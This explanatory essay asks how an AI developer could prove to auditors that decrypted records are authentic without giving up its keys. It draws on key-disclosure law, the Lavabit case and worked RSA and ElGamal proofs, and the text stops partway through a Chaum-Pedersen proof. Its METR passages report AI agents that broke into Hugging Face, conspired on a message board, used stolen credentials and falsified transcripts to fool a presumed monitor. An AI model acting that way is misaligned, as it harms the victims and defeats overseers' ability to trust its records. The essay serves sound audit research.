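# Compelled key disclosure and undeniable decryption: can an AI developer prove a decrypted record is authentic without handing over its keys?

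## What has to be proved, and to whom

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into unreadable data, the ciphertext, and a secret number, the key, turns it back. Some laws let the authorities demand the key itself, while others let them demand only the plaintext. The second duty is lighter, but the person under investigation does the decrypting and could hand over something else. Desmedt, Burmester and Seberry (2001) pointed out in *Equitability in Retroactive Data Confiscation versus Proactive Key Escrow* that, with suitable encryption, the key holder can prove that the plaintext is the right one without giving up the key. Companies that develop AI models now face similar requests from outside auditors. They also have secrets they will not share, and the question is how much of what an auditor wants to know they can prove without revealing those secrets.

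Suppose a hospital uses an AI model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. On 3 March, while tidying up the hospital's storage, the model deletes the backups. The model writes out its reasoning step by step before it acts, but the developer does not show that reasoning to the customer. An auditor wants to know whether the model understood what it was deleting, and asks the developer for the reasoning from that session. The developer decrypts its record of the session on its own machines and sends the auditor two pages of text, in which the model takes the backups for temporary files. If the text is authentic, the deletion was a mistake made in good faith.

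"Authentic" covers four separate claims here. The first is that the two pages are what the ciphertext decrypts to (correct opening). The second is that the record comes from this model, in this session, on 3 March (origin). The third is that nothing relevant is missing (completeness). The fourth is that the record shows an innocent mistake, as the developer says (meaning).

A developer can prove, without handing over its key, that it decrypted a record correctly. This does not prove the record's origin, completeness or meaning. The developer needs other means to prove those, and for some claims about meaning, no such means exist yet.

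The hospital is invented, but the request has a real and much larger counterpart. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts. To judge whether these were unredacted, the researchers relied on OpenAI's assurance and their own reading, in which they noticed no evidence of redaction.

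### Why the developer keeps its keys and its model

The developer has good reason not to give the auditor its key, even though that would be the simplest remedy. A single key may open every customer's records, while the auditor asked about only one session at one hospital. Desmedt et al. describe the same problem with police warrants, where investigators who have recovered a key can read messages sent well before the warrant began or well after it expired. Returning the key would not reliably end this access, because the borrower may have kept a copy.

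The reasoning itself has commercial value. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes the concern that an outsider with the hidden traces could extract a model's behaviour or replicate the developer's proprietary method for running agents. OpenAI acted on a similar concern even after giving the investigators access. Their private report to the company quoted more than a hundred raw snippets of reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

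An auditor who doubts the text might instead ask for the model, in order to run it again on the same task. A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers acquired in training. Anyone who has the files containing the weights can run the model without paying the developer and can try to remove its safeguards. For a company that sells access to a model, the weights are the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on "closed-weight" models, whose weights the developer has not released and outsiders cannot freely copy. Anyone with the weights and a particular input can also recompute, at least very nearly, the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing that input.

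The Hugging Face case favored the developer on this point too. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. The researchers spoke with nine OpenAI staff members but could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers.

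### Why the auditor does not take the developer's word

An auditor has reason to want proof whenever the developer chooses what to hand over and is better off if the two pages describe an innocent mistake, even if the auditor does not think the developer dishonest. Brundage and colleagues note that companies "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in many industries, and they propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They regard the top two levels as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A proof that would hold even if the developer were lying belongs at the top of that scale, so it is worth having even when the claim it supports is narrow.

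Computer records are also suspect because, as Roe notes in *Cryptography and Evidence*, people can easily modify what a computer stores, and so can falsify a record or rewrite it afterwards. People use cryptography as evidence in the hope of convincing an impartial adjudicator that a disputed event took place. That adjudicator is harder to convince than the auditor, because if the hospital sues, a judge who never visited the developer's offices will need evidence that does not depend on having been there.

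Visits of that kind are becoming common. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced on-site work by four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. How much they will see is in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

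On-site reading solves the developer's problem, because the key and the weights never leave the building. It helps the auditor less, because the auditor still has to rely on what the developer's software displays.

### The tools

In symmetric encryption, the developer encrypts and decrypts the record with the same key. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone may have the public key, which only encrypts, while the private key, which decrypts, stays with its owner. This difference matters to an auditor because a public key gives outsiders something fixed to check a decryption against, whereas a symmetric key has no public counterpart unless the developer publishes something extra.

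A hash function computes a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits, from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma produces an unrelated one. If the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a file with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are true.

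A commitment does the work of a sealed envelope. Call the record of 3 March *m*. That evening the developer draws a long random number *r* and publishes the hash

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*).

Outsiders cannot guess *r*, so they learn nothing useful about *m* from *c*. The developer cannot later find a different record *m′* and number *r′* that give the same *c*. When the auditor arrives in June, the developer reveals *m* and *r*, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

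In some encryption schemes, each ciphertext has only one possible plaintext, so the ciphertext alone fixes the record. Desmedt and colleagues call such encryption undeniable. The one-time pad, by contrast, combines the message with a random key of the same length, and some key will decrypt the ciphertext to any given text of that length. An auditor who received such a key could not tell whether the decrypted record was authentic, so even full disclosure of a key doesn't prove authenticity unless the encryption is undeniable.

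A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose two balls, one red and one green, look identical to a colour-blind checker. The checker hides them, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is guessing is right half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the checker is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red. In the hospital case, the statement would be "I hold the private key that belongs to this public key, and with it this ciphertext decrypts to these two pages."

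A film of the game with the balls would convince nobody else, since the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Likewise, a zero-knowledge proof conducted as a live exchange convinces the auditor who chose the questions, and perhaps only that auditor. Other versions produce a file that anyone can check later, and a developer that expects to go before a judge would want one of those.

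A log is the running record that a system writes as it works, including the customer, model, command and time.

### How each claim can hold while the next one fails

The four claims apply to any artefact a developer might produce, whether a log entry, a reasoning record, a model's output or a reading of its internal state. They are easiest to tell apart in the hospital case.

Suppose that in June, after the auditor's letter arrives, an employee writes two harmless pages, encrypts them with the proper key and files them under 3 March. The developer can give a valid proof of correct opening, because the ciphertext does decrypt to those pages, even though the record's origin is false. *CoIn* (2025), a scheme for checking whether AI providers overcharge for hidden reasoning, has the same problem. Customers pay for reasoning by the token (a word or part of one). The provider computes a fingerprint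 for each reasoning token, combines the fingerprints into a single value by repeated hashing, and gives that value to the auditor as a commitment to the whole. The customer then picks random tokens to check. A dishonest provider can still add fabricated tokens and pass the check on the token count, because the commitment fixes what the provider put in, whether or not the model wrote it.

A commitment published on 3 March would rule out the June forgery, but not one made that same afternoon. Dating records is difficult in practice. The Hugging Face transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed those times and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for twenty actions.

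Now suppose the model did write the two pages, in that session on that day. Before deleting anything, it had a second copy of itself look at the folder, and that copy recognised the backups. The second copy's reasoning is in another record, which the developer does not mention. The auditor's record meets the requirements of correct opening and origin, but the auditor still reaches the wrong conclusion because the other record is missing.

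METR faced this problem with transcripts from OpenAI. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, some of which were in the first set, by searching for the name of a message board that the agents had used to conspire. To estimate what was missing, the researchers drew a hundred messages at random from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. The agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the researchers put the share they had captured at a bit over 90%.

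The method is good, but it needs a second record that is itself reliable. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on machines running the software that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy but could not rule it out. In other cases there may be no second record to compare, or no record at all. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep.

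Suppose finally that the auditor has every record and all are genuine. In each one, the model's reasoning treats the backups as temporary files. The auditor can conclude that the model made an innocent mistake only if the written reasoning reflects what led to the deletion, and no property of the encryption can show whether it does. A model may also write with a reader in mind. The agents in the Hugging Face case wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they put much effort into falsifying them. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such substitution, though all those it found were small trials and easy to spot. If OpenAI had encrypted these transcripts and proved every decryption correct, the researchers would still have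 received the falsified entries.

Even an authentic record may be hard to understand. METR's researchers found snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context, and there was so much text that they had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI, which the researchers asked to review it, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

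## Orders to produce readable data and orders to hand over the key

If the deletion at the hospital led to a criminal investigation in Britain, Part III of the UK Parliament's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* would let the police require the developer to make its record of 3 March readable. In most cases the developer could comply by decrypting the record itself and keeping its key. The police can insist on the key only if the demand passes further tests. These cover access to other people's records and damage to the business, both of which an AI developer would fear.

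### How a British notice works

The police must lawfully hold the encrypted data, or expect to. An officer with the appropriate permission may serve a section 49 notice on a person if the officer reasonably believes that the person has the key and that disclosure is proportionate and necessary, for example to detect a crime or protect national security. There must also be no reasonably practicable way to get the readable data without a notice. The notice describes the data, gives the recipient a reasonable time to comply, and sets out what they must disclose and in what form and manner. A notice to a company normally goes to a director or another senior officer of the company.

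Under section 50, a recipient who has both the data and the means to decrypt it must disclose the data "in an intelligible form", and may use any key they hold to do so. They may hand over the key instead. They lose that choice if they do not have the data, if they cannot decrypt it without a key they lack, or if the notice states that they can comply only by disclosing a key.

Even then, a recipient with several keys has to disclose only enough to open the data in question, and may choose which. Many systems encrypt each session with a temporary session key and use a long-term key only to protect the session keys. Desmedt and colleagues point out that the key holder in such a system can comply by revealing the session key. If the developer stored its records this way, it could give the police the key to one session at one hospital and keep the long-term key that opens all the others.

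A notice can require a key only if a senior official has given a direction under section 51. For the police, the direction needs the express permission of a chief officer. Whoever gives it must believe that special circumstances would defeat the purpose of the notice, at least in part, if the recipient could comply without handing over the key. They must also believe that demanding the key is proportionate, after considering what other protected data it opens and any harm to the recipient's business. The police then have seven days to notify the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who reviews the use of these powers. An AI developer could argue strongly on both the other data and the harm to its business, since one key may open every customer's records, and customers may leave if they learn that the police have it. But the official only has to consider these factors, and the Act sets no threshold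 at which they rule out a demand.

The Home Office's code of practice for these powers, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), narrows them further. Investigators should demand a key only where they reasonably believe that the holder is unlikely to help, or that the help would be ineffective. The Home Office expects this to happen mainly with individuals who are under investigation. It suggests that a business can often produce the data more easily by running its ordinary decryption process. Investigators who took the key would have to set up a separate facility, and one of the firm's employees might end up operating it under their supervision.

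Part III does not require the recipient to prove that a plaintext is correct. Under section 56, making data intelligible includes restoring it to its condition before encryption, so an invented plaintext would not satisfy a notice, but the police would first have to find out that it was invented. Anyone who knowingly fails to make the required disclosure faces up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or indecent images of children. An officer could perhaps also ask for a proof of correct decryption when setting out the form and manner of disclosure, although the section does not mention one.

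The police can never demand a key that its owner intended only for signatures and has used for nothing else. Otherwise, in the hospital case, anyone who obtained the developer's signing key could sign new records in the developer's name, and a signature would no longer show where a record came from. The Act defines authenticity as whether data comes from a particular source and bears an accurate date, which is close to the claim of origin, but it uses the definition only to identify signatures and therefore which keys are exempt. A developer that wants this protection has to keep its signing and encryption keys separate, because the Home Office allows investigators to demand a signature key that has also been used to keep data confidential.

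France and Australia also accept help in place of a key. Article 434-15-2 of the French penal code punishes anyone who knows the secret needed to decrypt data connected with a crime and refuses a request from the judicial authorities to hand it over or use it. In Australia, section 3LA of the Crimes Act 1914 allows a magistrate to order a person to give the police the information or assistance they reasonably need to access data and make it intelligible. Neither provision requires proof that the decryption is correct.

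### Why the key is the heavier demand

Handing over plaintext discloses only the requested records, but a key can also decrypt records from before and after the period under investigation. British law tries to limit this exposure by imposing duties on whoever receives the key. They may use it only on data that they have the power to demand, must keep as few copies as possible, and must destroy them once they no longer need the key. The person who disclosed the key can sue if a breach causes loss, though the key's owner may never learn that someone has kept a copy.

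Key escrow goes further still, because people deposit their decryption keys, or shares of them, with official agencies before anyone suspects them of anything. The US government proposed one such scheme, the Escrowed Encryption Standard, in 1993 but never made it mandatory. Desmedt and colleagues compared it with the British Act, under which nobody has to disclose anything until an investigation has begun. The American procedures called for the authorities to return the key when the warrant expired, but if they did not, a defendant could not use the breach to exclude otherwise lawfully acquired surveillance evidence.

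An escrow agency also holds a store of keys that a later government could take over. Desmedt and colleagues consider a coup, after which the new regime could read the old messages of everyone whose keys were in escrow. Without escrow, it would have to coerce people individually. Senders could protect themselves in advance by erasing the random numbers they had used in encrypting, which would leave them nothing to reveal. Recipients could not do the same because they need their private keys to read their messages, and Desmedt and colleagues left the question of how to protect them as an open problem.

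An AI developer that stores encrypted records of its own systems is in the recipient's position. As long as it keeps the key, an authority can demand any record the key can decrypt. Destroying the key protects the developer's customers but also destroys the evidence an auditor would need after an incident.

Desmedt and colleagues concluded that the British Act, though heavily criticized in the press, protects privacy better than escrow does. Their argument requires that the key holder can comply without handing over the key and that the authority can check whether the plaintext is correct. With some public-key systems, the authority can re-encrypt the plaintext under the public key and compare the result with the original ciphertext. With others, the key holder must supply a zero-knowledge proof. Neither check is reliable if the encryption is deniable, meaning that the key holder can convincingly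 decrypt one ciphertext to more than one plaintext.

### The Lavabit case

A US case from 2013 shows what can happen when a company offers data that the authorities cannot check. Lavabit was an email provider with more than 400,000 users and a single owner, Ladar Levison. According to Judge Agee's appeal court opinion, *In re: Under Seal* (2014), the FBI obtained an order on 28 June 2013 to install a device on Lavabit's system. The device was to record one user's metadata as it arrived for sixty days, including login times and the addresses on emails, but not the contents of messages. Levison told the agents that he would not comply. They understood that he could decrypt the information but that he did not want Lavabit to defeat its own system.

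On 13 July Levison offered to collect the data himself. He would record when the user logged in and out, the internet address of the connection, and header lines such as sender, recipient and date. He wanted $2,000 for the work and proposed to deliver the data at the end of the sixty days, or occasionally before then if his schedule allowed. Daily delivery would cost another $1,500.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013), the prosecutor rejected the offer the same day because it did not provide the data in real time and the fees were not clearly the "reasonable expenses" that the law allowed. Another reason, according to Agee, was that the government could not have verified that the data was accurate, which was a particular concern because Lavabit seemed hostile to the government.

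The dispute then turned to Lavabit's private keys. There were only five, one for each protocol for sending and receiving mail, and the same keys served every user. The government said it needed all five to follow one account, because the person under investigation might use any protocol. Levison objected that handing them over would compromise all the secure traffic on his network, including his own. Someone who held the keys could indeed read messages in transit and impersonate Lavabit's server, and in some circumstances could also decrypt older traffic.

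Levison let the FBI install its device in July. But without the keys, much of the data it captured was unreadable, and the device could not pick out the traffic of the user under investigation. On 1 August the court ordered him to hand over the keys. The next day he gave the FBI an eleven-page printout of them, largely illegible because it was in what looked like four-point type. The court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and on 7 August he delivered the keys in electronic form and shut Lavabit down.

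The government said that software would filter out other users' data before any person saw it, and the trial judge found it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect that data. The government was thus asking Lavabit's users to trust a process they could not check, much as Levison had earlier asked the government to do. The appeal court upheld the penalty in April 2014 but did not decide the main legal question, whether the surveillance statute entitles the government to a provider's keys, because Levison had not properly raised his arguments in the lower court.

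A proof of correct decryption would have met only part of the government's objection. Once the FBI's device was in place, the government had its own copies of the encrypted traffic, and in principle Levison could have proved that a given login record matched a given piece of it. But the government could not tell from those copies which traffic belonged to which user. Levison could have left out half of the user's logins and proved the rest correct, and the government would have had no proof that the records were complete. The government also wanted the data at once, and a proof would not have prevented Levison from delaying delivery.

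British law might have led to the same result through a different process. Before demanding the keys, a chief officer would have had to weigh the effect on the other 400,000 users and the harm to Lavabit's business. But Levison had resisted for weeks, and the Home Office reserves demands for keys for cases where help is unlikely to be given or to be effective. A provider that wants to keep its keys therefore has a practical reason to offer data early, in a form the authority can check.

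### What a person reveals by decrypting

Desmedt and colleagues noted that compelled disclosure may be unconstitutional in countries that protect people from incriminating themselves. In the United States, that protection has forced courts to ask when the state is relying on a person's honesty and when it can check for itself, a question an auditor also faces.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling people to give testimony that incriminates them. The police may still make a suspect give a blood sample or put on a shirt, because neither act communicates what the suspect knows or believes. Handing over documents is harder to classify. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court recognised that people who produce papers in response to a demand tacitly admit that the papers exist, that they have them, and that they believe these are the papers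 demanded. The Court still allowed the demand in that case. The government already knew what the act would convey and did not need to rely on anyone's truthfulness, so the testimony was a "foregone conclusion".

*Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) describes how badly US courts disagree about applying this doctrine to encrypted devices. Massachusetts's highest court has ruled that the state can compel people to enter their passwords, but Indiana's has ruled that it cannot. New Jersey's supreme court has allowed orders to disclose the password itself, while Pennsylvania's has refused to allow them.

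Cohen and colleagues attribute the confusion to disagreement about how to adapt rules that courts developed for physical documents. In their view, a person who obeys such an order implicitly asserts both "I can do it" (ability) and "I did do it" (conformity). Courts have paid close attention to ability, usually by asking whether the government already knows that the person has the password, but have said much less about conformity. Some have ignored it, some have left it for the trial, and some have held that decryption authenticates itself, reasoning that only the right password can produce readable text.

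Deniable encryption shows why that theory fails. Some systems accept a second, "duress" password, which opens the device but shows only harmless contents and hides the real ones. In *Commonwealth v. Gelfgatt* (2014), a Massachusetts case, the order told the defendant not to enter a fake password, though the court had no way to check. Cohen and colleagues object that such an order relies on the defendant's truthfulness, which *Fisher* rules out. A person under such an order must choose between lying, defying the court and incriminating themselves.

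The law professor Orin Kerr argues instead that the only assertion a person makes by unlocking a device is "I know the password". If the government already knows this, he argues, it can compel the act, whatever the device contains. He compares it to opening the door of a room full of treasure, which is testimony that the person can open the door but not testimony about the treasure. He thinks duress passwords are unlikely to raise serious constitutional problems, because the government will not notice that someone has used one. In earlier work, Aloni Cohen and Sunoo Park argued, by contrast, that if the government cannot tell whether a person used the real password or a duress password, it is relying on that person's word, and so it cannot compel decryption unless it has some way to distinguish the two.

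Kerr's answer may be enough to decide what a court can order. It doesn't help an investigator determine whether the contents are authentic, because the investigator is worried about a forgery that nobody notices.

### A check that the authority can run

Cohen, Scheffler and Varia propose that the government specify a check in its order and let the person do anything that passes it. Instead of "enter your true password", the order might read "do something that gets this device past its login screen". The person can then no longer disobey undetected, because anything that passes the check counts as obedience. This leaves open whether the person is able to pass the check, and whether passing it gives the government what it wanted.

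They call the first of these properties demonstrability. Let *V* be the check, *R* the person, including what they know, and *N* the rest of the world, including the device. The government's evidence *E* rules out some combinations of *R* and *N*. *V* is demonstrable if there is some feasible action *A\** that the person could perform, and that would pass *V*, in every combination that *E* leaves possible. The government must describe this action to the court, but the person may choose a different one.

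Demonstrability alone is a weak requirement, because a check that accepts any action satisfies it. An order to toss a coin and report heads or tails is also demonstrable, since the person can always comply, but the government learns nothing by accepting the answer.

The second property, entailment, deals with this. Let *T* be the action that the government really wants, such as decrypting the device honestly and handing over the contents. *V* entails *T* if there is a feasible procedure *P* such that, whatever the person did to pass the check,

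*P*(*τ*, *N′*) = *T*(*N*, *R*),

where *τ* is the transcript of the check and *N′* is the state of the world afterwards. In words, the government can work out from any passing response exactly what honest compliance would have produced. The procedure has to be feasible because otherwise the government could "work out" the contents by trying every possible key, and the person's response would be irrelevant.

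When the government seizes a laptop with one password and one set of contents, the check is whether the laptop displays something readable. If the evidence establishes that the owner knows the password, the owner can always pass the check by typing it in, so the check is demonstrable. If the evidence also establishes that the laptop has no hidden functions, anything the owner does to unlock it will reveal the same contents, so the check entails honest decryption. If the government cannot show that the owner knows the password, the result fails, because the evidence does not rule out that the owner is unable to unlock the laptop.

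If the laptop also has a duress password that replaces the contents with any text the owner likes, the owner can still pass the check, so the government may compel them to unlock the laptop. But passing the check no longer requires honest decryption, and the owner may lawfully use the duress password. This position falls between Kerr's and Cohen and Park's. The government needs further evidence to require more than this. For example, if it knows that a particular file is on the laptop, it can require that file to appear.

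If the government's evidence does not rule out a duress password, it loses entailment, even if the laptop has no such password. An auditor who watches the developer's software decrypt the hospital record on a screen is in much the same position. The text may well be the true plaintext, but the auditor could be sure only by knowing everything the software can do.

Commitments avoid this difficulty. Suppose the developer published a commitment to its record on 3 March, and an authority has evidence that the developer can open it. The authority can demand an opening and check it against the published value. If no commitment can be opened in two ways, any response that passes must disclose the original record. Cohen and colleagues prove this for commitments that are impossible to open in two ways, even with unlimited computing power. For commitments that are merely infeasible to open in two ways,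 such as those made with a hash function, they expect the result to hold against anyone with limited computing power.

An order to create a commitment gives the authority no such assurance. Suppose the developer published nothing in March and the authority orders it in June to commit to the true record. The developer could commit to a string of zeros instead, and because a commitment hides its contents, the authority could not tell that it had. Cohen and colleagues prove that no check can guarantee that someone has performed such an act, and that the same is true of orders to encrypt something. The developer therefore has to make its commitment before anyone has a reason to dispute the record.

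Another of their results covers cases where the authority does not know what a right answer would look like. They imagine an order to name a place where a person has been during the past week, setting aside the rule against compelling spoken testimony. If the government has no evidence of the person's movements, "Boston" will pass any check that an honest answer would pass, even if the person has never been there. More generally, a check that the person is sure to be able to pass cannot guarantee a true answer unless some single answer is correct in every situation the evidence leaves possible. More evidence can only help the government, because the person can still pass any check they were sure to be able to pass before, and has fewer ways to evade it.

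Cohen and colleagues call this a reasonable and coherent reading of the doctrine, but they do not claim it is the correct one. They also assume that the government's evidence is true.

### Using the framework in an audit

The privilege would not protect the developer in the hospital case. The US Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations cannot invoke it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court added that someone who holds a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that doing so would incriminate them personally. The framework therefore cannot help an AI company resist an order, but an auditor can use it to work out what a request will achieve if the developer is dishonest.

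If an auditor asks only for the model's reasoning from 3 March, the developer could send invented text. It is much stronger to also ask for a proof that a particular ciphertext decrypts to the text supplied. If the encryption is undeniable and the proof is sound, a dishonest developer cannot feasibly pass the check with any other text. The auditor therefore learns what honest decryption would have shown, and the developer keeps its key.

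The stronger request still assumes that the ciphertext is the one from 3 March. In the framework, that is part of the evidence, which Cohen and colleagues assume to be true. Pages forged in June would therefore still pass the check. Proof of origin has to come from something else, such as a commitment the developer published at the time.

An order to "send us every record relevant to the deletion" has the same weakness as the question about the past week. If the auditor does not know how many records there are, a response with one missing looks the same as a complete one. To tell whether the developer has fully complied, the auditor needs independent evidence of what should be there, such as the copy of the agents' message board that METR's researchers had.

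### What authorities can demand of AI developers

European regulators can demand information from AI developers and access to their models. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply its documentation and any other information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, though a regulator could argue that the wording covers them. Neither article requires the provider to prove that what it supplies is authentic, but the Commission can fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.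 The British Act uses the same kind of deterrent against a false plaintext.

The incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois require less. A developer must give its own account of certain events but does not have to hand over keys or weights. LaRoche observed that these laws do not specify what evidence the developer must keep. An official who doubts a report may therefore have nothing to check it against.

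Courts can order AI developers to produce the underlying records. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that conversations without any copied text could also bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. As in the Lavabit case, the company had proposed to select the data itself, and the other side wanted all of it. Here the court could order full production without demanding a key, because the publishers wanted a fixed set of past conversations that OpenAI could supply in readable form. The order did not cover the model's weights or require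 OpenAI to prove cryptographically that the conversations were the ones its systems had recorded.

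## Proving a public-key decryption without revealing the key

The laws and court orders described above do not require proof that a decryption is correct, but cryptographers have known how to prove this for public-key encryption since the early 1990s. With small numbers, the proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The proof is useful only if the encryption is undeniable.

### Ciphertexts with one plaintext

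Most public-key encryption mixes a fresh random number into every message. Write *C* = *E*(*m*, *r*) for the ciphertext that message *m* and random number *r* produce under the recipient's public key. Desmedt and colleagues call a scheme undeniable if, for all messages and all random numbers,

*E*(*m*, *r*) = *E*(*m′*, *r′*) implies *m* = *m′*.

Two different messages then never produce the same ciphertext, whatever random numbers go into them.

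This definition doesn't settle whether anyone can show which message a ciphertext contains, so Desmedt and colleagues add two more. A scheme is "receiver coercible" if the recipient can recover both *m* and *r* from the ciphertext. An authority that receives both can check *m* by encrypting it with *r* and comparing the result with *C*. A scheme is "receiver coercible with proof" if the recipient can prove in zero knowledge that *m* is the right message. The word "coercible" fits a suspect under pressure from the police, but a developer that wants to convince an auditor also needs one of these two properties.

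The developer counts as the recipient here, even though its own software writes the record, because the logging machine needs only the public key and would normally discard *r* after encrypting each entry.

The one-time pad fails the first definition. Suppose the message is a single digit, and encryption adds a secret digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. The ciphertext 7 could be a 4 encrypted with the key 3 or a 2 encrypted with the key 5, and no public information rules out either key.

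In *Deniable Encryption* (1997), Canetti, Dwork and colleagues showed that public-key encryption can also let the sender lie about what was sent. Their construction uses a set of numbers that anyone can draw from but only the recipient can tell apart from random numbers. In the simplest version, the sender transmits a member of the set to mean 1 and a random number to mean 0. A sender who transmitted a 1 can later claim that the number was random, and nobody without the recipient's secret can show otherwise. The fuller version allows lies in both directions. The sender transmits a row of numbers containing an odd count of members for 1 or an even count for 0, and can later change the apparent message by passing off one member as random. An investigator has a small chance of detecting the lie. That chance falls only in inverse proportion to the length of the row, so making detection very unlikely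 requires a very long ciphertext.

This freedom is a disadvantage for honest senders. Canetti and colleagues observe that someone who can open a ciphertext in many ways cannot convince anyone that a particular opening is authentic, even when it is. So a developer that wants to be able to prove what its records contain must give up, before any dispute, the ability to lie about them.

### RSA: encrypt again and compare

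RSA is one of the oldest public-key systems and the easiest to check. Suppose the public key is *n* = 33 and *e* = 3. To encrypt the message 4, the logging machine cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. To decrypt, the developer raises 31 to a secret power, here 7, and divides by 33, which leaves the remainder 4.

When the developer tells the auditor that the plaintext is 4, the auditor cubes 4 modulo 33, gets 31, and compares it with the ciphertext. Cubing modulo 33 gives a different ciphertext for each of the 33 possible messages, so no other message would pass, and the developer can prove its decryption just by stating the plaintext.

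But outsiders can run the same check. Someone who suspects that a log entry reads either "backup kept" or "backup deleted" can encrypt both phrases with the public key and see which result matches the logged ciphertext. Raw RSA always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so it is insecure whenever an attacker can guess the message.

Practical systems avoid this by combining the message with a random number, in a step called padding, before applying RSA. An outsider who guesses the message must then guess the random number too. The developer recovers both when it decrypts, so it can give both to the auditor, who repeats the padding and encryption. Padded RSA is therefore receiver coercible in Desmedt and colleagues' sense. The proof is not zero-knowledge, because the auditor learns the random number as well as the message. Revealing that number is usually harmless for a log entry,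 but Gjøsteen, Haines and colleagues warn in *Verifiable Decryption in the Head* (2022) that publishing the randomness in one lattice-based scheme could help an attacker link votes to voters.

### ElGamal: a proof without the random number

In some systems the recipient can read the message but cannot recover the random number. The best known is ElGamal. It also uses remainders, this time on division by a prime number, here 23. The successive powers of 4 are then

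4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6, 1,

after which they repeat. These eleven numbers form the group in which the calculation takes place. The developer picks the secret key 3 and publishes 4³ = 18. With numbers this small, anyone can look along the row and find that 18 is the third power. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to do so on an ordinary computer. This is the discrete logarithm problem.

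All arithmetic here is modulo 23. To encrypt the message 9, the logging machine picks a random number, say 5, and computes 4⁵ = 12. It also computes the mask 18⁵ = 3 and multiplies the message by it, which gives 27, or 4 modulo 23. The ciphertext is the pair (12, 4).

The developer does not know the 5, but it can compute the mask another way, as 12³ = 3. Both calculations equal 4¹⁵. It then divides 4 by 3, which in this arithmetic means finding the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 3, and gets 9.

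The pair (12, 4) has only one plaintext under the public key 18, because only one power of 4 in the row equals 12. That fixes the random number, and with it the mask and the message. ElGamal is therefore undeniable. But the developer can't reveal the random number, because finding it from 12 would require solving a discrete logarithm. In Desmedt and colleagues' terms, ElGamal is receiver coercible with proof but not receiver coercible.

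The developer could tell the auditor that the mask was 3, and the auditor could then divide. What the auditor cannot see is whether 3 is the right mask. The developer has to show that the same secret power that turns 4 into 18 also turns 12 into 3. David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published a proof of this kind in 1992:

1. The developer picks a fresh random number, here 7, and keeps it secret. It sends the auditor 4⁷ = 8 and 12⁷ = 16 as commitments.
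2. The auditor picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, here 2.
3. The developer multiplies its secret key by the challenge and adds the 7, which gives 7 + 2 × 3 = 13. Since the powers repeat every eleven steps, it sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 2.
4. The auditor checks two equations. The first compares 4² with 8 × 18², and both leave 16. The second compares 12² with 16 × 3², and both leave 6.

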